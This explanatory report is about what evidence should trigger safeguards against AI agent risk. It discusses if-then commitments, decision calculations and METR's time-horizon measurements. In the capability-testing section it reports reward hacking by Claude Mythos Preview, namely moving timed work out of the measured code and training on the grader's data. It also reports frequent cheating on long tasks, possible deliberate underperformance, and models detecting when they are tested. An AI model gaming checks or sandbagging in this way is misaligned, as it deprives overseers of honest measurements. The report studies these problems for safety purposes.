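# Early Warning or Strong Evidence: What Should Trigger Action on AI Agent Risk

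## What a trigger for agent risk is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent takes the action itself, often over many steps and with little human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, warns that this autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

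Companies that build agents and governments that regulate them can limit that harm, for example by restricting who uses a model, filtering its outputs, watching its activity or holding back its release. All of these measures cost money or get in the way of useful work, so someone has to decide what evidence justifies them. A trigger is a signal, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated response once someone observes it. An alarming test result is not a trigger if the company only starts debating what to do after seeing it.

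The signal can come from capability tests, usage data or incident reports. A capability test is a controlled trial of what a model can do, usually run by its developer or an outside evaluator. Usage data shows how people use deployed agents and comes from providers' logs, tool downloads or surveys. Incident reports describe events in which an agent caused harm or exceeded its permissions.

### If-then commitments

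The best-known trigger in AI policy is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024): if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if it needs more time to implement them.

In his worked example, a model can coach a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. These restrictions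 do not apply to models that lack the capability.

Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" half a tripwire. Companies more often call it a capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a typical definition from Anthropic, which describes the threshold as a level fixed in advance that signals a meaningful rise in risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones.

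Such a commitment is appealing partly because people can accept it while disagreeing about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it will arrive next year can sign expecting safeguards to be in place by then, and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign expecting the commitment to require little more than testing.

Evaluators cannot run the decisive experiment, in which amateurs would make and release a real weapon, so they set easier tasks. A commitment can also include a buffer, so that it takes effect when tests suggest the capability is near. OpenAI did something similar in February 2026 with its coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework bars the release of any model rated "high" risk in areas such as cybersecurity until safeguards are in place. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to reach that level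 in cybersecurity and activated the safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

The "if" half need not name a capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 16 companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment. Transformer, a publication on AI, reported a proposal for a policy blueprint that would tie responses to either a specific capability or a specific demonstrated harm. So a trigger can be set almost anywhere between a model first showing an ability and someone getting hurt, and the choice matters a good deal.

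### From ability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. That is, a model can do something, people get access to it, they use it widely, something goes wrong, and serious harm follows. The paper's running example is spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to particular people. For each stage of that example, the table gives the kind of evidence that covers it and a measure that could stop the process there.

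| Link | In the phishing example | Evidence that covers it | A measure that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can do something | A general-purpose model can write tailored phishing messages | Capability tests | The developer trains the model to refuse such requests |
| People get access | Criminals can reach the model | Usage data | The developer releases it in stages, or only through a service it controls |
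| They use it widely | Criminals automate messages aimed at a company's staff | Usage data | The company makes staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Something goes wrong | A criminal gets into the company's systems | Incident reports | Staff learn to spot phishing, and few of them can open sensitive files |
| Serious harm follows | A foreign state buys an arms maker's secrets and copies the weapon | Incident reports | The company has planted false documents among the real ones |

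Bernardi and colleagues also apply the chain to accidents, and they note that some cases of lost control over an AI system may involve no user, only a system in operation. If an agent assigned to clear out old files deleted a firm's only backup, the same five links would describe what happened.

The middle of the chain determines exposure, meaning how widely agents are used, with what permissions and in what settings. One model can read a calendar in one firm and pay invoices in another, and its score on a capability test is the same in both. For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat capability as a proxy for risk. They consider it a better proxy than training compute and easier to measure than risk itself. They link capability to risk with a risk model, which maps the pathways from risk factors to harm. They advise first deciding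 how much risk is acceptable, then using that figure to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds because direct estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to base decisions on.

Incident reports cover the far end of the chain, but they can also cover events that caused no harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes near misses, in which someone narrowly averted harm but the episode exposed a fault that other systems may share. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require confirmed harm before most reporting duties begin. Incident triggers of this kind come late partly because legislators chose to require harm first. Under the Californian law, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

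### How early a signal comes and how much it proves

Lead time is the time between a signal and the harm it warns of, and response time is the time between the signal and a working safeguard. A trigger can prevent the harm only if its lead time is longer than the response time, so how early it must come depends on the risk.

For fraud, a late signal may be enough. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, imagines a model that is very useful to fraudsters. The first incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps with the same AI, before losses grew too large. He concludes from cases like this that a quick, cheap safeguard doesn't need an elaborate commitment, since developers can put it in place as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. He reserves commitments made years ahead for safeguards that are costly or slow to build. Anthropic's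 experience gives a rough sense of how long a slow safeguard takes. The company wrote its first safety policy in September 2023 and activated the stricter safeguards it described there in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Some of those twenty months passed before any model needed the safeguards, so the actual response time was shorter, but the company also had to develop new filters for dangerous content.

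The first incident involving a weapon of mass destruction may be the catastrophe itself, in which case a trigger that waits for an incident leaves no useful time to act. Gomez and colleagues name three conditions that together justify acting before harm: the window for intervention is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Public health has a precedent in the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

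An early signal is of little use if it provides no evidence that the risk is real. Evidential strength is how much more likely a signal is if the risk is real than if it is not. A signal that appears in 80 percent of cases where the risk is real and 40 percent of cases where it is not has a strength of two, which is weak. If it appeared in only 4 percent of the cases where the risk is not real, its strength would be twenty. A false alarm is a trigger that fires when the risk is not real, and the kind of buffer Karnofsky describes gains lead time by accepting more false alarms.

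An easy test can give strong evidence that a model is harmless but only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model would pass a biology quiz 99 percent of the time and a harmless one 60 percent of the time. A pass is then only 1.65 times more likely from the dangerous model, while a failure is 40 times more likely from the harmless one. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It put the safeguards in place anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

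Dutch water planners have faced the same difficulty in deciding when rising seas call for new defences. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, judge a warning signal by its timeliness and reliability, which correspond roughly to lead time and evidential strength. They also ask whether the signal can be measured, whether it convinces people, and whether it is connected to the institutions that would have to act on it. Anthropic's signal was good enough for the company's own decision but not convincing enough for anyone else.

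Signals nearer to harm tend to be stronger evidence, mostly because fewer uncertain steps remain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four steps lead from a model's dangerous ability to serious harm: people get access to the model, they use it widely, something goes wrong, and the failure leads to serious harm. If each step follows from the previous one half the time, the chance of serious harm is one in sixteen at the start, one in eight after access, one in four after wide use, and one in two after the initial failure. Access is then about twice as likely in cases that end in serious harm as in cases that do not, wide use is five times as likely, and an initial failure is fifteen times as likely. But by the time of that failure, three of the four steps at which someone could have intervened have already happened.

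This tendency has exceptions in both directions. A signal close to harm can be weak if nobody can tell what caused the harm. When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to psychological harm from chatbots and to floods of sexual deepfakes, they could not establish for any single interaction whether the harm would have happened without the AI. An early signal can also be fairly strong. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. Passing one would be much stronger evidence than passing a quiz, though it would still not prove that the model raises real-world risk. Such tests also take time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to clarify its biology results, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. A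 test may also give no signal at all. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Checking whether the usual order holds for agents requires looking at what the tests, usage records and incident reports showed, and when.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm.

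Early action can go wrong even when the risk is real, because the measure may be badly chosen and, if it is a law, slow to correct. Rules based on training computation may be an example. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computation. Bengio and colleagues say this may undermine such thresholds.

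That slowness also makes waiting risky. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so any signal strong enough to convince a legislature may come too late for the government to respond before harm occurs. Governments also see less than developers do, since companies keep private much of what they know about their models' training and internal test results. Agreeing on a response beforehand can shorten the delay, which is a large part of the case for triggers, but someone still has to choose the signal. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave that choice to governments.

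There are two positions on what should trigger action on AI agent risk. The precautionary position is that evidence of dangerous capability should trigger safeguards before any harm occurs. Raman and colleagues take this position, urging developers and governments to "err on the side of safety". The opposing position is that intervention should follow mainly from deployment evidence, meaning usage data and incident reports about agents in real-world use.

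## Calculating when to act early and when to wait

The dispute over whether to act early or wait for strong evidence is partly about how large the loss would be and how much safeguards would cost. Two people who accept the same test results and incident reports can still want different triggers if they estimate those amounts differently.

A company is about to release an agent. There is a 5 percent chance that the agent poses a serious risk, for instance that criminals could use it to empty customers' accounts. If the risk is real and nobody responds, the loss is L. The response is a set of safeguards that costs C each time the company installs it, whether or not the risk is real. The company can tie this response to either of two signals:

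- A capability test fires in 80 percent of cases where the risk is real and 20 percent of cases where it is not. It comes early, so acting on it averts 80 percent of L.
- An incident signal, such as a set number of confirmed thefts in a month, fires in 90 percent of real cases and 1.8 percent of the others. Its evidential strength is fifty, against four for the test, but acting on it averts only 30 percent of L.

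Across 1,000 such releases, the risk would be real in 50. The test would fire in 40 of those 50 and in 190 of the other 950, so the company would respond 230 times. The 40 useful responses would each save 0.8L, so acting on the test is worth 0.032L − 0.23C per release. The incident signal would fire in 45 of the real cases and about 17 of the others. Each useful response would save 0.3L, so acting on incidents is worth 0.0135L − 0.0621C per release.

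Doing nothing is worth zero by definition, so the best choice depends only on the ratio of L to C. If the ratio is below about 4.6, neither trigger averts enough harm to justify its cost, and the company should do nothing. Between 4.6 and 9.1, it should wait for incidents. Above 9.1, it should act on the test, because the extra harm averted (0.0185L) exceeds the cost of the extra responses (0.1679C). The table shows the average value per release if the safeguards cost $10 million.

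| Loss if the risk is real | Acting on the test | Acting on incidents | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | −$1.34 million | −$0.22 million | Do nothing |
| $80 million | +$0.26 million | +$0.46 million | Wait for incidents |
| $200 million | +$4.10 million | +$2.08 million | Act on the test |

In the last row, the company acts on the test even though 83 percent of the test's alarms are false. But if the test fires in 40 percent of harmless cases rather than 20 percent, the threshold for acting on it rises from 9.1 to about 19, and a company facing a loss of $150 million should act on incidents instead.

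The company could also use both signals, acting on the test and keeping the incident signal as a backstop for risks the test missed. If the two signals err independently, this lowers the bar only from 9.1 to 9.0. A clean test result still leaves a 1.3 percent chance that the risk is real, so once the loss L exceeds about 96 times C, installing the safeguards whatever the result is better than relying on the test alone.

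Seismologists face a similar choice when they set earthquake alerts. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagined a system that has the size and location of every earthquake the moment it begins. Its alerts would still often be wrong, because the shaking at a given spot varies by about a factor of two around the best prediction. When they set both the damage level and the alert level at strong shaking, 63 percent of the outcomes that mattered were missed alerts and only 25 percent were correct alerts. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so the few that produce stronger shaking than predicted account for most of the damaging shaking. They found that users who can tolerate false alerts, meaning those with a small C in the example, do best by asking for alerts at a level of shaking well below the one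 that would harm them.

### Lead time against response time

The 80 and 30 percent figures in the example represent the effect of timing. When the response time exceeds the lead time, acting on a signal can prevent only part of the harm. The preventable share depends on how much harm occurs before the safeguard takes effect.

If harm is proportional to exposure and exposure is growing fast, small delays matter a lot. Suppose exposure doubles every two months until someone fixes the underlying flaw, which ends the harm. A safeguard that starts working 4.6 months before the fix averts 80 percent of the total harm, and one that starts working a month before it averts 30 percent. A delay of just over three and a half months could therefore account for the whole gap between the two signals in the example.

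The slower the response, the more exposure grows before a safeguard starts working. If exposure doubles every two months and the response takes a year, exposure doubles six times and grows 64-fold. Agents that handled 10,000 payments a day when the signal appeared would be handling 640,000 a day when the safeguard started working. An agent that caused one incident a month would be causing 64, even if it were just as reliable as before. The growth factor is two raised to the power of the response time divided by the doubling time, so cutting the response to six months reduces it to eight. The two-month doubling time is an assumption that can be replaced with a rate measured from usage data. No such rate lasts forever, and exposure can grow 64-fold only if it starts below one sixty-fourth of its ceiling.

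The trigger therefore has to be set for the exposure expected when the safeguard is ready. If a safeguard takes a year to build and must be working by the time an agent has a million users, work has to start at about 16,000 users. Suppose the failure it guards against happens once a month for every 100,000 users. When the agent reaches 16,000 users, there is about a 64 percent chance that no such failure has happened yet, so a trigger based on incidents would probably not have been met.

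Different people also control different parts of the response time. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay in governing AI-driven robots into the time until their effects become visible, the time until institutions begin a substantive response, and the time until support reaches the people affected. The first part shortens the lead time, because nobody can act on a signal they haven't seen, and the other two make up the response time. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it takes concrete action, such as changing an enforceable obligation or opening a formal regulatory review, so public statements and preliminary consultations don't qualify. If reporting rules cover few deployments, a regulator may respond promptly to everything it sees and still miss most of what is happening.

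In extreme cases, the places that most need a warning get none. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* calculated lead times for users who want an alert only for strong shaking. Fewer than 1 percent of the sites that would shake that hard had a positive median lead time. Even in the most favourable earthquakes, only 19 percent got any warning, and it was always less than ten seconds.

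### The value of waiting for information

The company in the example chooses a trigger once and keeps to it, but a decision-maker can often delay the choice and learn something in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper the same year, worked out the value of waiting when one of the options cannot be undone. Their standard case is wild land that someone could develop now or later.

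The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. Preserving a forest throughout yields benefits of 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Preserving it now and clearing it later yields 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who commits today to preserving the forest forever gets 190 on average. An owner who preserves it for now, learns its value and then decides gets 320 or 140, which averages 230. The extra 40 is the value of being able to use that information, and the owner would lose it by clearing the forest today.

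*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the general result. If A and B are the uncertain future payoffs of two options, then E[max(A, B)] is never less than max(E[A], E[B]), where E means the average over all possible outcomes. Choosing after learning the payoffs is therefore, on average, at least as good as choosing whichever option looks better beforehand. While waiting, however, the owner gives up whatever the forest land would have earned as a farm. Waiting also has this value only if the owner learns something by waiting and can still act on it.

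Both sides of the dispute over agents can use this argument. It favours holding back an agent's release if the release cannot be undone, and holding back a safeguard if the safeguard is the costly step. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes the same conflict in pollution policy. A power company cannot recover the money it spent on expensive filters if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But some pollution stays in the air for decades, and a stricter limit later will not remove it, which is a reason to act early.

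Pindyck finds no general rule for which effect is stronger. Most of the climate studies he reviews that leave out catastrophes favour moving slowly. In his own models, this is because a policy commits society to a large cost at once, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution. Including a catastrophe can reverse the result if its likelihood rises steeply with the amount of pollution. One study that placed the catastrophe at an unknown threshold found that strong caution was best. The argument for a short delay is weaker for AI agents if exposure grows as fast as in the example above, because most of the harm then occurs in the last few months.

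In the worked example, the better trigger depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Suppose a bank can trace and return stolen money, so that acting on incidents undoes 80 percent of the loss, as much as acting on the test prevents. The incident trigger is then better at any size of loss, because it catches more of the real cases and produces far fewer false alarms. If the harm is instead an irreversible leak of secrets, acting on incidents averts nothing, and the test is the better choice once L exceeds about 7.2 times C.

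### Whether waiting teaches anything

Economists who have applied this theory to AI disagree mainly about where the information comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however few industries use the technology. They also assume that some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back if disaster strikes. Under these assumptions, the best path is to adopt slowly at first and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. They also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities.

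Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the choice between acting early and waiting depends on the assumption about learning. In his model, people can discover the harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 10 in each. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. If full use in the first period would reveal the harm, and people could then stop, the limit rises to about 18 percent. Between those two limits, a planner would accept an average loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful.

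This result is weaker but still holds when adoption cannot be reversed. With the same figures and an 8 percent chance of harm, a planner who could not reverse adoption would start at about 64 percent of full use instead of 100 percent. Gans also finds that a somewhat pessimistic planner, who would otherwise not adopt the technology, may start on a small scale to learn.

The right assumption for AI agents depends on the harm. Researchers can test whether an agent can write working attack code without releasing the agent to anyone, but they can't easily test what happens when millions of people let agents negotiate with each other. Gans expects laboratory testing to be least reliable where AI interacts with human behaviour. So waiting to deploy is more valuable for the first kind of risk than for the second.

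Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a regulator dealing with a firm that may know more than the regulator and may ignore some of the harm to others, and they assume no one can scale the technology back once the firm has scaled it up. They show that the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A cap would also help with the timing problem. If it stretched the doubling time from two months to six, exposure would grow fourfold during a year-long response instead of 64-fold.

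### Why a cheap, reversible response can start earlier

A cheaper response raises the ratio of L to C. In the example, a possible loss of $20 million did not justify a $10 million response. If the safeguards cost $1 million instead, the ratio rises from 2 to 20 and the company should act on the test.

Reversibility also reduces the cost of false alarms. Suppose the company discovers each false alarm and lifts the safeguards after spending only a tenth of C. Acting on the test then costs 59C over 1,000 releases instead of 230C, and it is worthwhile once L exceeds about 1.8 times C. Waiting for incidents is no longer the best choice at any value of L. This holds whenever the company can recover at least about 55 percent of the cost of a false alarm.

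A company can also begin with part of the response. Suppose it limits a new agent to small payments for a few months. This costs a tenth as much as the full safeguards and averts 20 percent of the loss instead of 80. Acting on the test in this way is worthwhile once L exceeds about 2.9 times the cost of the full safeguards, and the company can wait to add the rest until incidents confirm the problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a similar approach for firms deciding whether to adopt AI, in which a limited pilot lets the firm learn before making an irreversible commitment. The paper repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision has this kind of value only if the possible loss is limited and there is a real choice to make later. A "temporary" safeguard that nobody is responsible for reviewing would not meet these conditions, and the company should treat its cost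 as permanent.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, but nobody knows them for AI agents. The decision depends heavily on the 5 percent estimate. When the ratio of L to C is 20, someone who puts the chance of a real risk at 5 percent should act on the test, but someone who puts it at 1 percent should wait for incidents. At 1 percent, acting on the test makes sense only once the ratio reaches about 48, while at 20 percent it makes sense as soon as the ratio exceeds 2.5. Much of the disagreement over triggers could therefore come from different starting estimates that neither side can verify.

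Other industries have better figures. Koessler and colleagues note that American aviation rules allow no more than one failure that would prevent a safe landing per billion flight-hours. The OECD chapter points out that when the probabilities are unknown, waiting may still help because it may reveal them. Under the precautionary principle, people would act before the probabilities are known, because a lack of proof should not delay protection against serious harm.

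People may also game the signal once money depends on it. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A developer could likewise get a low result on a capability test by choosing easy conditions or making little effort to draw out what the model can do. If this cut the share of real risks that the test catches from 80 to 40 percent, the bar for acting on the test would rise from 9.1 to about 59, even though the risk itself would be unchanged. Incident signals have the same weakness if the firms that must report failures also pay for the response.

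Finally, the example treats the risk as fixed, though a response can change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that slower scaling gives people time to develop protections, and a dangerous technology may become safe while they wait. Gans finds that preparing to limit the damage can reduce the value of learning through use, because less harm is left to discover and avoid.

A successful response also prevents the thefts that would have confirmed the risk. If the company acts on the test and no thefts follow, it cannot easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the alarm was false, and it needs to know which to get the savings from reversibility. It could learn more by lifting the safeguards for a small group of users whose losses it can refund.

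## Capability tests and the warning they give

The capability test in the worked example had known error rates, but in practice evaluators struggle even to measure what the strongest agents can do. The best-known attempt comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The best agents had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025 and about a working week by November 2026. For several months in between, they were too capable for METR to measure reliably.

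### How evaluators test an agent

An evaluator turns a language model into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and shows it the results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave most of their agents a basic scaffold for running Python code and shell commands.

The researchers used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading-strategy testing program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. A program scored every attempt. When the score was graded, the researchers converted it to a pass or a fail by comparing it with what humans achieved, so partial progress on a hard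 task usually counted as a failure.

METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, with bonuses for success and speed, and averaging the times of successful attempts. These people have no prior knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project may need far less time. When contractors tried to fix real problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

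According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators now begin by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The scaffold and the software around it can affect the result. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, the time horizon estimate for OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were within the margin of error.

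The evaluators then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. They repeat each task because agents are inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It never solved another third, and it solved the rest some of the time.

Next they check whether the agent really did the task. An agent can pass by exploiting the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the problem, describes two cases from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model had to speed up training code, and it found a function that ran outside the timed part of the test and moved all the relevant work there. In the other, it had to build a forecasting model, and it found the data the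 grader would use and trained the forecasting model on them.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs in which agents cheated, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR corrects the scores. Cheating is common on the hardest tasks. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR risk assessment, agents cheated in at least 16 percent of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. At that rate, an agent that seemed to pass half of the long tasks would really have passed 42 percent.

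An agent could also fail on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back in tests, and METR has improved the automated monitors that look for this. Unnoticed deliberate failure is worse for a trigger than unnoticed cheating, because it prevents the safeguards from starting, whereas cheating can cause a false alarm.

### Reading the horizon off the curve

METR plots the agent's success rate on each task against the logarithm of the time a human takes, so that going from one hour to two covers the same distance on the chart as going from eight to sixteen. It then fits a logistic curve, which starts near 100 percent for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The formula is

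p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks that closely resemble many others get less weight.

When t equals h, the fraction t/h is one and p is one half whatever the value of β, so the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 has a predicted chance of success of 80 percent on a 15-minute task, 50 percent on a one-hour task, 20 percent on a four-hour task and 11 percent on an eight-hour task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model that Kwa and colleagues tested, came close to this curve, with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes.

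The horizon measures the difficulty of the work an agent can do, though it is often mistaken for the time the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The measure applies mainly to software tasks. A METR note on its limits (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive screens poorly.

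The relevant point on the curve depends on the risk. A company that lets an agent make payments needs to know how often it fails on routine work, and can learn very little about that from a 50 percent horizon. On the same curve, the one-hour agent's 99 percent horizon would be 36 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. It estimates that measuring them properly would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

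A criminal can often make do with a less reliable agent. If an agent succeeds at a four-hour task 20 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 67 percent chance of at least one success. GPT-5's results suggest that attempts are far from independent, since it failed some tasks every time, so retrying helps less than this calculation implies. But an attacker who can easily retry may still find an agent useful for tasks well beyond its 50 percent time horizon.

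### The ceiling reached in 2026

A set of tests becomes saturated when models pass so many of the hardest tasks that the tests can no longer measure the models' capabilities. On most benchmarks, the scores then bunch together near the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR's estimate can instead keep rising, but its range of uncertainty widens because the agent fails too few tasks for METR to set an upper limit.

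In January, METR (2026) tried to stay ahead of AI agents' progress by enlarging its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. No task took longer than 30 hours. People had been timed completing only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR estimated the length of the others. In a March study of its own methods, METR (2026) found that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

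The table shows how the estimates changed. The estimates for the first four models date from January 2026. A correction in March lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval | Top of the interval divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 2.7 |
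| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

Estimates become fragile near the ceiling, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result from about 14.5 hours, the figure at the time, to 8 or 20. After METR had corrected its error, leaving out the tasks it had published lowered the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7. In another check, METR treated the model as having never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which extends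 it towards longer tasks, where there are few data points to constrain it.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR posted the result on its website with a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A result like this can still set off a trigger if the trigger is low enough. If a company had promised new safeguards at a horizon of eight hours, it would have had good evidence that the model had passed that threshold. With a threshold of 40 hours, it could not have told, since 40 is well inside METR's interval. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the model, gives evidence of a longer horizon. It notes that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic expects to take an expert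 more than 40 hours. It also extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the model's horizon at 87 hours, which is above the top of METR's interval.

METR had also started to rely on other tests. For a risk assessment it described in June, METR (2026) used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from companies about how they use agents internally. In one benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could already recreate some programs that would take people weeks.

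### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the best models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

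That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. In January, METR had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The new figure falls between the two, so it does not show that growth sped up again during 2026.

The rate of growth is more certain than any one model's horizon. If METR chooses tasks that suit AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between an old model and a new one changes little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

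A doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Improving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

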